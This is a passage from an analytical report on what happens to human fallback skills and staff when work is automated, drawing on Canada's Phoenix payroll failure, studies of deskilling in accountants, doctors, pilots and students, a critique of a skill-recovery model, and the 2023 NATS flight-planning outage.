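IBM then suggested postponing the launch to July and August 2016. Regan Watts of IBM told the Senate committee that government managers needed everything running by April because the advisers had already received their layoff notices. IBM had an interest in blaming the timetable, but *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study the government commissioned from Goss Gilroy Inc., reports the same constraint. It says that the notices took effect on 1 April 2016, and that delaying them would have broken an agreement with the unions unless the most senior officials approved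 an exception. Removing the fallback therefore helped fix the date by which Phoenix had to be in use, whether or not it was ready.

### When the government could still have gone back

The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. The plan dealt mostly with Phoenix failing to operate at all, and in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix would keep running while staff solved the problem. It didn't say how staff would solve it or who would be responsible. The department also asked every other department to write its own plan. It gave them a template but no guidance, and only days to finish.

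On 11 February 2016 the consulting firm Gartner, which another part of the government had hired, warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider this advice before they launched Phoenix in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February. The other 67 followed on 21 April.

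The old system kept paying employees in those 67 departments until April. Jean Goulet, from the Auditor General's office, told the Senate committee that returning to it after a catastrophic failure might have been possible for a while, though his office had not checked. That option probably lasted about five weeks, until the advisers' notices took effect on 1 April and officials began converting the second group's data to Phoenix at about the same time.

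During those weeks, officials thought the launch was going well. Marie Lemay, who became the department's most senior official on 11 April, told the Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (2016) that there had been very few complaints. Even in May, only 77 were unresolved. But the Auditor General's staff later examined the pay issued on 6 April and found errors for about 30 percent of employees. By mid-July, 720 people had reported receiving no pay, and about 80,000 more were missing supplementary pay such as overtime. Complaints lagged behind the errors, and by the time they became numerous, the old system was no longer paying anyone.

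Public Services and Procurement Canada's *2015–16 Departmental Performance Report* (2016) lists starting to decommission the old pay system in a group of tasks that began in December 2015, two months before Phoenix launched. Neither that report nor Goulet's testimony gives a date for the final shutdown. The last departments stopped using the old system in April 2016, and that date matters more for anyone who wanted to go back to it.

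Judy Foote, the minister responsible at the time, later told MPs that the government had continued because officials had said there was "no going back", according to a transcript republished by openparliament.ca. She said the government had moved to different systems and couldn't bring back the advisers it had let go or put into other jobs. Her successor, Carla Qualtrough, told the Senate committee in 2018 that there had been no existing system to stay with because nobody was left to run it.

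The claim that the advisers couldn't come back was too strong. In July 2016 Lemay said that the unions were helping the department rehire former advisers temporarily. By 19 September the department had 220 people in four temporary offices, Foote told MPs (Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Evidence*, 2016). But they worked on Phoenix, and returning to the old system would also have required moving the data back and reconnecting it to departments' personnel records.

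Foote also testified that officials had assured her Phoenix was ready, so she may not have wanted to go back. Her testimony therefore doesn't show that the missing staff prevented her from doing so. Lemay gave MPs a different reason for not stopping after the first launch, the difficulty of running two payroll systems at once. Staff had to learn one while using the other, and employees moved between departments on different systems. Looking back, she said she would have wanted extra advisers available but would still have gone ahead with the second launch.

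### Rebuilding the staff without recovering the service

The department promised to clear a backlog of about 82,000 cases, roughly half of which predated Phoenix, by the end of October 2016. But more than 494,500 requests were outstanding by June 2017, according to the Auditor General. About 51 percent of employees had errors in the pay issued on 19 April 2017, compared with 30 percent a year earlier. The government owed C$228 million to people it had underpaid and was owed C$295 million by people it had overpaid.

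New staff took a long time to become useful because the job was hard to learn. Goss Gilroy heard that someone new to federal pay could need several years to master it, and that the government had eliminated the old adviser positions with no formal way to pass on what those advisers knew. Advisers in Miramichi told senators in 2018 that their general training had recently fallen from 18 months to 12, and that they received only four days on Phoenix itself.

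Delay also created more work. Phoenix could automatically process acting pay, the extra money someone earns while temporarily filling a more senior job, if a manager approved it promptly. If the approval came months late, an adviser had to process it by hand. Late cases could therefore take much longer than new ones, which the simple backlog formula does not account for. Some Miramichi staff wanted to keep the software because it handled routine transactions four times faster than before, while others wanted to scrap it because pay for earlier periods needed so much manual work.

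By 2020 the government had replaced the missing advisers, at least in number, after about four years of rebuilding. Anita Anand, then the minister, told MPs that it had more than 2,000 advisers, according to openparliament.ca. The Auditor General's figures imply about the same number before centralisation, although Goss Gilroy put the original workforce at 2,500. By November 2020 the government had invested C$1.381 billion since the launch in delivering pay and dealing with pay problems, according to the Government of Canada's *Phoenix* (2020).

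On 30 May 2018, the backlog stood at 596,000 requests, down from 633,000 in January. In its report that July, the Senate committee calculated that clearing them at the recent pace would take more than five years, until about autumn 2023. But the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System*, published in March 2026, reports a backlog of 410,270 transactions in April 2023. The number then rose to 447,080 before falling to 233,653 on 30 September 2025. Two thirds of those were more than a year old, and 7 percent were more than six years old. Progress was clearly slow, although the 2018 and later counts may not cover exactly the same transactions.

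Two agencies' experiences suggest that keeping advisers would have reduced the harm. Statistics Canada kept its teams of advisers in six regional offices. About 20 percent of its 7,500 employees had had a pay problem, and the number was declining when its officials spoke to senators in 2018. Correctional Service Canada, the prison service, had laid off all its advisers as its pay services moved to Miramichi. More than two thirds of its 18,000 employees had an open file at the pay centre, and its representative said the situation wasn't improving.

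The comparison is not entirely fair. Prison staff work shifts and overtime, and some receive isolation allowances, none of which Phoenix could handle properly. Statistics Canada's payroll, with five unions and 11 collective agreements, wasn't simple either, but it was probably easier. The agency's advisers also had to use Phoenix. They could catch and correct its errors, which limited the damage, but keeping them didn't give the agency a way to stop using the software.

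The pay centre later restored part of the old arrangement. It had organised its staff by type of transaction, so an adviser might deal with employees from many departments. Centralisation had removed advisers' familiarity with particular departments, and hiring more people had not been enough to restore it. In a pilot, the centre assigned 25 advisers to three organisations with 10,000 employees, so that they could learn those organisations' pay rules and work with their personnel staff. The pilot went well enough for the centre to plan the same change for all 46 departments by July 2019.

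### Moving to another automated system

The government did not plan to return to the Regional Pay System or to manual payroll. It first funded work on a new system in its 2018 budget, and in June 2025 it decided to go ahead with Dayforce, commercial software that it described as "AI-powered", as CP24's *Federal government moving ahead with new pay system to replace Phoenix* (2025) reported. The preliminary cost given in the 2026 audit is more than C$4.2 billion, excluding important costs that departments will have to pay to make the change.

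This time, senior officials rejected moving about 350,000 people at once. According to The Canadian Press' *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025), the government would pay extra to run Phoenix and Dayforce together because officials thought a single switch would be worse. Gartner had recommended something similar in 2016. The department planned to finish the move by 2034, but in January 2026 it shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to reduce the cost and complexity of running two systems. If it meets the new schedule, it will have used Phoenix for about 15 years.

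Even this slower move is risky, because existing errors could pass into Dayforce if staff don't clear the old backlog first. The department is therefore concentrating on the organisations that will move first. It cut the backlog at Shared Services Canada, the government's technology agency, by 61 percent between April and September 2025. The backlog for departments outside the first group fell by only 21 percent.

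After the audit, later in March 2026, Alex Benay, the official leading the change, announced he was leaving because his team no longer needed him. He wrote that the total queue and the number of cases more than a year old were at their lowest levels ever, according to GX94's *Key figure in Phoenix public service pay transition says he's leaving* (2026). Public Services and Procurement Canada (2026) says it is applying Goss Gilroy's lessons to Dayforce, including keeping enough experienced staff until the new system is stable and having a detailed contingency plan that those staff can readily carry out. The planning phase runs until June 2027, so it is too early to know whether the department will follow them.

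### How far Phoenix supports each view

Phoenix gives the dependence argument its best support so far. The government kept full legal authority over its payroll, but within months it no longer had an easy way to stop a system that was paying people wrongly. Employees had to be paid every two weeks, so the government could not end most of the system's work, as Australia did with Robodebt. Managers could issue emergency salary advances by hand, and Correctional Service Canada made about a hundred advances and priority payments each pay period. These helped people in the worst situations but came nowhere near replacing the payroll system.

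The experienced advisers were still doing the work when the government eliminated their positions, because it expected software to make them unnecessary soon. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone lost skills through delegation, and it is a poor match for Bainbridge's plant operators, who forgot how to run a plant while a machine ran it for them. It is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, except that the government removed existing staff as well as losing a reason to train new ones.

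Some of the fallback would have disappeared even without Phoenix. In 2007 the department warned that the old system relied on staff who were due to retire, and turnover among advisers was high. The Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) still gives that turnover and the failing software as reasons for the project. By 2010 the department described the old system as "close to imminent collapse". It ran for another six years, so it could perhaps have lasted a little longer, but going back to it would only have been a temporary solution.

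People who think capacity can be rebuilt can point to the 2,000 advisers and to Dayforce, since the government did hire new staff and is replacing the faulty system. But they expect the disruption to be temporary, and 15 years is a long time to wait for a working payroll. The recovery also shows that a fallback needs more than trained staff, because the old software was out of use by the time the government had enough of them. The government never seriously tried to restore that software, though, so the case doesn't show that a return was impossible.

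The cost figures best support the upkeep view, that organisations should pay to keep a fallback. Benay put the cost of fixing the payroll problems at more than C$5 billion, equal to about 70 years of the savings the government had expected. CP24 gave a lower figure of at least C$3.5 billion since 2017. Keeping the advisers for another year would have forgone roughly C$70 million in savings. On Benay's figure, that would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 1.4 percent chance of avoiding the whole bill, or more than a 14 percent chance of avoiding a tenth of it.

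This calculation leaves out the cost of running the old software alongside Phoenix. More advisers would not have supplied Phoenix's missing functions, but they would have given the government time to find and fix the faults while the old system still paid people. The savings plan made this option hard to choose because it counted the advisers' departure as a benefit from the first year.

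## How fast unused skills fade and whether they come back

Canada's pay advisers lost their jobs before their skills could fade. An accounting firm in Finland is probably the closest real case to the deskilling that Bainbridge feared, because it kept its accountants and they still lost the skill. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened after the firm removed the software its accountants had relied on, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer account.

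### An accounting firm that removed its software

The software handled fixed assets, such as the buildings, cars and machinery that a company owns for years. Accountants spread the cost of such an asset over its life, which they call depreciation. In Finland the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax, and someone has to track the difference from year to year. Otherwise the two sets of figures stop matching up correctly, and the error becomes hard to trace. With the software, an accountant only had to enter what an asset had cost and how to depreciate it. The program did the rest and produced reports that looked like the tax office's own forms.

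The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the books for other companies. The later study reports that it adopted the software in 2008 and removed it in 2015, but the earlier paper reports over a decade of use. Managers removed the program, which had nothing wrong with it, because they wanted one uniform system. The new system had no equivalent function, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in spreadsheets.

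The accountants often didn't know how to calculate or report it. They also didn't know that some of the steps existed, so they couldn't tell the people planning the new system what it needed to do. The planners left out a function they called a "luxury feature", which turned out to allocate the differences between accounts and tax. Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match, and the accountants discovered that nobody had been allocating the differences. When the head of the unit asked one accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the old software's report.

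Nobody noticed the loss while the software worked. The software rarely made mistakes and its supplier kept it up to date with the law, so the accountants stopped checking its output and paid little attention in training sessions. They seldom opened the function that explained its calculations. The firm had made one person responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, and that person left soon after the decision to drop the software.

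The accountants recovered their skills in several ways. They could still open old client records in the discarded program, so they copied its tax form into a spreadsheet and worked backwards to see how the program had calculated its figures. They read the regulations, solved cases together and wrote manuals. The firm paid the software's supplier to fix the worst errors and sent staff to courses that were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the removal, their skills were clearly improving. The recovery took a lot of time, and one accountant who had previously handled fixed assets alongside her other work now spent most of her day on them.

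Frimpong cites this case to support his claim that removing a system doesn't restore the human capacity it displaced. He is right in that the skill didn't return by itself. But the accountants regained much of it while still serving clients, and the firm never reinstated the software, so the case also supports the view that organisations can rebuild lost capacity. The firm was lucky to have help from two sources that knew the work well: the head of the unit and the supplier, which had built a program for this one task. A company that sells a general AI model may employ nobody who understands its customers' work.

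The evidence comes from people's recollections. Neither study tested what the accountants could do before, during or after the automation. The earlier paper relies on three people who had used both systems. The later one draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, but many of those people had little to do with fixed assets.

The accountants also differed in their experience of doing the work by hand. One, whom the later study calls Sue, had done it for years and forgotten how. Another, Amy, joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points. Because neither could do the job once the software was removed, it is easy to miss that only Sue had lost a skill. She had to remember how to do the work, while Amy had to learn it for the first time. Studies of automation and skill often measure the loss of a skill and describe it as a failure to learn, or the reverse.

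### Experienced people who stop practising

Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced Polish doctors in a paper published in 2025. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers used past records from four centres that had introduced such a tool. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, more than 1,400 in total, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025).

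Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the tool arrived and in 22.4 percent afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

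The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes during the same period could have contributed. The centres did many more colonoscopies after the tool arrived, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in about 25 percent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The researchers told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That difference could be real, but chance would also produce it, because a centre with an unusually good first period will tend to do worse in the second.

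The reason detection fell would matter a great deal to a hospital thinking of withdrawing the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that using it had a negative effect on the doctors' behaviour. Doctors who had merely got used to waiting for the tool to highlight something might recover within days of losing it, whereas doctors who could no longer recognise a flat adenoma would need retraining. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't follow the doctors after a permanent return to unaided work.

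Airline pilots have had much longer to lose their manual skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automation one system at a time. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of that time in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows the pilot what control inputs to make.

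The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. On the approach to the airport area, pilots flying without either aid strayed from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and almost always held their course. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, all but one could tune the equipment, but seven missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. When the researchers made the instruments give false readings, pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but in the airspeed failure, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off.

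Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so their results can't show how much skill anyone had lost. An older experiment gives some reason to think that much of the weakness was forgetting. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a set standard, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills held up well, while memory for procedures and the ability to keep track of the aircraft's position got much worse. Most of the office work that governments automate is closer to remembering a procedure than to steering, so skill at it may fade at the faster rate.

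Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the differences in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think that pilots can keep their skills by closely following what the automation does. That would be an easy way to maintain a fallback, but the correlation could also mean that weaker pilots are more easily distracted. Pilots who had sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

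### People who never acquire the skill

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, students practised problems and then took an exam without help. Some practised with only their books and notes, some with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints and withheld answers. Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice than students without AI, but 17 percent lower on the exam. Students who used the hint-giving version did about as well on the exam as those without AI.

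The students were learning the material for the first time and had no skill to lose, so the 17 percent is not evidence of deskilling, though people often cite it that way. The chatbot had let them finish the exercises without learning what they were meant to teach. A change in the software removed most of the harm, so the difference between the two chatbots is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep human capacity.

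*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports an Anthropic experiment, found something similar among working programmers. In the experiment, 52 mostly junior programmers did a task with an unfamiliar software library, and half of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz soon afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people would need if they had to take over from an AI system. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the higher scorers may have been keener to learn.

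Both experiments assigned people to groups at random, which makes them stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy or pilot studies. But they tested people within hours, on a narrow task. Neither shows whether someone who learns less on a first attempt catches up over the following months, or what happens to a profession whose newcomers train this way for a decade. The experiments suggest that an office can begin to lose its manual fallback as soon as trainees start using AI.

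### A model in which lost skill barely returns

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to describe forgetting and relearning with a single pair of equations, and conclude that heavy delegation can become practically irreversible. The first equation gives the rate at which human capability, *H*, changes:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

Capability runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate. The first term is learning, at a rate set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, a share of 1 − *D*, and they learn fastest when about half skilled. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning, for example through education. The second term is forgetting, which is scaled by β and increases with delegation.

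The second equation describes how delegation changes:

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D*]

*K* is the AI's capability, on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ sets how strongly they respond) and when others are delegating too (δ). As long as *K* is below 1, a society can settle into either full skill with no delegation or full delegation with no skill, depending on where it starts.

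Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness and an AI that failed 5 percent of the time. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. They name the effect after an ecological paradox in which better-fed prey can destabilise the balance between predator and prey.

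The threshold may partly reflect how the simulation begins. The simulated people start with an average capability of 0.8, so from the first step an AI at 0.85 is slightly better than the average person and an AI at 0.75 is slightly worse. Park and colleagues report how the threshold changes with learning, forgetting, social pressure and the range of tasks the AI can do, but not how it changes with this starting point, even though the starting point determines the outcome in their equations. They say that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model and that nobody has observed it.

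To place real systems on the scale, the paper divides an AI's score on four professional and academic tests by an expert's score. The ratio is 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. But the simulation's steps have no stated length in days or years, so the model can't be used to predict when the collapse should become visible.

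The paper reports that requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more capability than the baseline, but they would still lose more than 60 percent of what they started with. At *K* = 0.9, capability (*H*) falls from 0.8 to 0.305, compared with 0.159 in the baseline. Even doing 40 percent of tasks without AI raises the final value only to 0.528. More frequent AI failures also preserve capability, which ends at 0.346 if the AI is unavailable a quarter of the time and 0.127 if it never fails. If the model is right, a fallback needs far more practice than a yearly drill.

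### Testing the claim that recovery takes centuries

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. In their supplement, they give a figure of about 2,000 steps for people to get back to half of full capability, starting from none and with the AI removed completely.

The equation gives a much shorter time. With delegation held at zero, it becomes

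d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*),

and integrating it from 0 up to some level *h* gives the time needed:

*t* = ln[(*h* + ε) / (ε(1 − *h*))] / [α(1 + ε)].

For *h* = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4.6/α. The simulations use α = 0.05, so recovery takes about 92 steps rather than 2,000. The larger figure is 1/(αε), which assumes that learning stays at its initial, slowest pace. In the equation, learning speeds up as people gain skill. Reaching a capability of 0.1 takes about half of the 92 steps, and going from 0.1 to 0.5 takes the other half.

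The paper's main text contradicts the supplement. The main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps for ε = 0.01, which is almost exactly what the formula yields for people who start at 0.01 instead of zero.

The answer in any real unit of time depends on α, and the paper uses three very different values:

| Where the paper uses it | α | Time from zero to half capability | Time implied by 1/(αε) |
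|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for separate skills | 1.0 | 4.6 sessions, weeks or months | 100 |
| Simulations | 0.05 | 92 steps of unstated length | 2,000 |
| School maths scores in 15 countries | 0.013 | 352 years, if the unit is a year | About 7,700 |

The α in the first row is a fixed convention, not an estimate from data. Taken literally, it would mean that someone with no flying ability could become half as good as an airline pilot in under five months. The last row does allow centuries, but forgetting is also slow there. With the paper's β of 0.004 a year, a decade of complete delegation would remove only about 4 percent of a society's capability, and losing half would take 173 years.

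The simulations don't support the claim about a decade, however long each step is taken to be. For recovery from zero to take even 200 years, each step would have to last at least 2.2 years. A decade would then be fewer than five steps, and with the baseline β of 0.03, five steps of full delegation remove only about 14 percent of capability. Recovery is also faster than loss. Capability takes 130 steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.01 under complete delegation, and 78 steps to return to 0.5 through practice without AI.

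Recovery time is also less sensitive to ε than the paper's timescale, 1/(αε), suggests. If ε were a tenth as large, that timescale would grow tenfold, but recovery time would rise only from 92 steps to 138. Recovery becomes impossible only when ε is exactly zero, meaning that nobody with the skill is left and there is nothing left to learn it from.

The trap in the equations comes from people choosing to delegate again. If an organisation with little skill left withdraws most of its AI but keeps a small amount in use, delegation at first grows about nine times as fast as skill (with the simulations' values and *K* = 0.9), so people are soon relying on the AI again. In this model, a withdrawal lasts only if someone keeps the AI out while people relearn. A court order or a statute could do that, but an office manager under pressure to clear a backlog might find it harder.

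### What the forgetting rates measure

Park and colleagues derived the forgetting rates from published studies of separate skills, including the studies of the Polish doctors, the students and the pilots. For each study, they calculated the constant rate of forgetting that would produce the reported decline over the period of exposure.

For pilots, they treated a 38 percent failure rate (six out of 16 flew the wrong heading) as a 38 percent loss of capability. They argue that the two are approximately equal if nearly everyone could once do the task, but that doesn't follow. Suppose pilots once averaged 85 points on a navigation test, with a standard deviation of 5 and a pass mark of 70, so that almost all of them passed. If the average fell to 71.5 and the standard deviation stayed the same, 38 percent would fail, but the average score would have dropped by only 16 percent.

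The choice of task matters even more. One of the 16 pilots failed to tune a beacon, while 15 made at least one error during the exercise. The same calculation over the same 240 months gives forgetting rates for these two results that differ by a factor of about 43. With so few pilots, the true failure rate behind the 38 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent.

The paper takes its rate for students from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students were learning new material, so the rate doesn't measure forgetting. The paper also spreads the 17 percent gap over four sessions as though it had built up gradually, although each session ended with its own exam. It says that students with the hint-giving chatbot "recovered fully", but they had never fallen behind.

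Park and colleagues report forgetting rates of 0.002 a month for pilots, 0.02 a week for doctors and 0.047 per 90-minute session for students. They say the rates vary by a factor of about 25 between skills, but that figure compares the pilots' monthly rate with the students' rate per session. The doctors' rate is about 0.087 a month, more than 40 times the pilots' rate.

The paper's main test uses maths scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. PISA tests different teenagers each time, so falling scores mean that newer students learned less, for whatever reason, and not that anyone forgot. The paper's reason for choosing its own model over a simpler one of exponential decay is that its own model needs three parameters and the simpler one needs 16. But the count of three appears to leave out the starting capability that the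 equation also needs for each of the 15 countries. Counting those would add about 69 points to the model's BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The model leads by only 26 points, so it would lose unless the extra parameters also improved its fit.

The general idea still holds despite these problems, because skills do fade without practice and people without any skill do learn slowly at first. But the model gives no reliable estimate of how long a real organisation would take to recover. The Finnish accountants' two years is a better guide, even though it comes from one firm and nobody measured their skill. The accountants also had people and documents to relearn from, which the model reduces to the constant ε.

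### How the US Navy relearned celestial navigation

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, regretted it and later resumed the training. Navigators using this method measure the height of the sun, moon or stars above the horizon with a sextant, note the exact time, and use published tables to work out the ship's position. Satellite navigation made the skill seem obsolete, so the US Naval Academy dropped its course in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended training across the fleet in 2006.

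The Navy reversed the decision in stages. Training for ships' navigators returned in 2011, and the Academy began giving brief lessons again in 2015. The Navy had become worried that an enemy could jam or disable the satellites, leaving ships without a backup.

The Navy didn't have to rediscover celestial navigation. It had ended fleet training only five years earlier, so many serving officers had already learned the method. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, partly because international standards still require officers on merchant ships to be able to find their position from the sky. Governments had also kept publishing the *Nautical Almanac*, which gives the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars for every day of the year, and the *American Practical Navigator*, a manual first published in 1802.

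The Navy was rebuilding a backup and kept using satellites, so its officers could learn without having to run a whole fleet by sextant. An officer who has had only a few classroom lessons may also struggle to take sightings on a rolling deck. Still, the Navy restored the training fairly easily, largely because a rule had kept merchant officers learning celestial navigation even though they hardly ever needed it. If merchant shipping had dropped the subject when the Navy did, the manuals would have survived, but fewer people each year could have taught from them.

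## How much work a manual fallback can carry and what it costs to keep

The US Navy's retraining doesn't show how much work a revived skill can carry, because no fleet had to depend on it. During an outage, people do have to depend on the fallback. But outages are an imperfect test of withdrawal, because people will put up with a bad week when they know the system is coming back. Staff work extra shifts, customers wait and managers postpone what they can, but they can't do this indefinitely. On the other hand, managers can usually prepare for a withdrawal, whereas outages come without notice.

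### Sixty flight plans an hour

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software that turns airlines' flight plans into data for controllers stopped working at NATS, the UK's air traffic control company. The plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris included the code DVL, which stands for both Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software used the wrong one, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it, and the software shut down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and also shut down, about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

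According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software typically processed 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter about 60 an hour by hand. They had seven terminals, which they normally used to correct the few plans that the software rejected. NATS's other control centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but its staff were not trained to enter complete plans. The process was mostly manual in the late 1990s, and NATS says it was automated in 2004.

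Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, but there was less time than that to find the fault, because the data goes out of date as aircraft change speed, route and height, and somebody has to type in the changes. NATS thought that after about two hours there would be more changes than staff could enter. Storing more data would have helped little, because by the fourth hour nearly all the information controllers need is about new flights or changes to the oldest entries, and staff would have to type in both.

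At 11:00, two and a half hours after the failure, NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour across the UK. It cut the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00. The last limit was half the number of plans staff could enter an hour, because they had to give priority to aircraft already in the air, including those about to arrive from neighbouring countries' airspace. A fallback can take on less new work than its total throughput if the same people also have to handle work already in progress. Staff did find 365 flights they could safely exempt from the limits.

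Engineers restored the software at 14:32, and NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03. It counted 5,592 flights that day, about three quarters of the 7,536 forecast. This was mostly because the outage was short, controllers had stored data for the first few hours, and many long-haul aircraft had already taken off. The manual fallback contributed little, since staff could enter plans at less than a tenth of the usual rate. If the software had stayed off for good, only that manual capacity would have been left.

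Airlines cancelled 1,600 flights that day and another 400 over the next couple of days, The Independent reported, because aircraft and pilots were in the wrong places. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, some of whom didn't complete their journeys until the following weekend. The independent review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines. NATS found no safety incidents.

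By the evening, air traffic was unusually light. At 20:30 controllers expected four arrivals an hour at Gatwick instead of about 20, because airlines had already cancelled flights. Passengers were still stranded, but processing flight plans faster could no longer help them.

### What standby staff would have cost

NATS told the panel that providing 80 percent of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, rostered around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. Processing 640 plans an hour would also take about 75 terminals, each working at the same speed as the existing seven. NATS called a standby team that could match the software "impractical and uneconomic", and the panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified it.

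The costs and benefits are more evenly balanced than that suggests. If the extra staff had prevented the whole loss, they would have been worth paying for provided an outage this bad happened at least once every seven to nine years. The software failed after just under five years of use at NATS, but one failure is weak evidence of the long-run rate, and NATS has since fixed the fault. The staff would also have prevented only part of the loss. But NATS would have had to pay them, while airlines and passengers bore most of the cost of the outage, the same problem as in the benefits office example. NATS's safety objection was stronger. Typing in that many plans would produce more errors, and airlines change their plans more often during disruption, which adds to the typing.

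The panel also considered paying for faster repairs. A specialist engineer was on call at home that day and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS estimated that keeping such engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel thought this might be worthwhile in the summer. But NATS calculated that even if the engineer had already been on site, a likely solution would not have emerged until 11:23, too late to avoid the restrictions.

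NATS staff did not call the software's supplier until more than four hours after the failure, and the supplier then found the solution within about half an hour. Calling earlier would have taken almost no effort. That lesson is useful for outages, but it doesn't help with a withdrawal, when nobody wants the system repaired. An organisation that learns only from outages may get much better at restoring its software and still be no more able to work without it.

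The Civil Aviation Authority's panel also recommended that airlines, airports and NATS regularly rehearse major failures together. A report on a 2014 outage had already criticised their lack of joint planning. In 2023 NATS's conference-call system couldn't cope with the number of airlines and airports that needed information, and the panel thought realistic testing would have exposed this. Rehearsals cost far less than employing 200 staff. They help people manage with 60 flight plans an hour, but they don't raise that rate to 640.

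### Hospitals, aluminium plants and a brewer

In May 2021, criminals attacked Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, with ransomware. According to a briefing from the US health department (HHS), the attack encrypted 80 percent of the service's IT, hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and full recovery took four months. The Stack reported that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services such as surgery and radiotherapy. The health service said at the time that appointments in some areas had fallen by 80 percent.

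The independent review of the attack published by HSE (2021) found that the services best able to keep treating patients were those that still relied on paper records, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. Their staff were already using paper, so they didn't have to revive an old method. Elsewhere, staff could record the day's work on paper but couldn't look up a patient's earlier scans or test results.

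The health service was lucky to recover in even four months. The criminals released a decryption key six days after the attack, and according to the review, recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without it. The health service later told a member of parliament that the attack had cost it about €80 million by October 2022. That figure doesn't include the harm to patients whose treatment was delayed.

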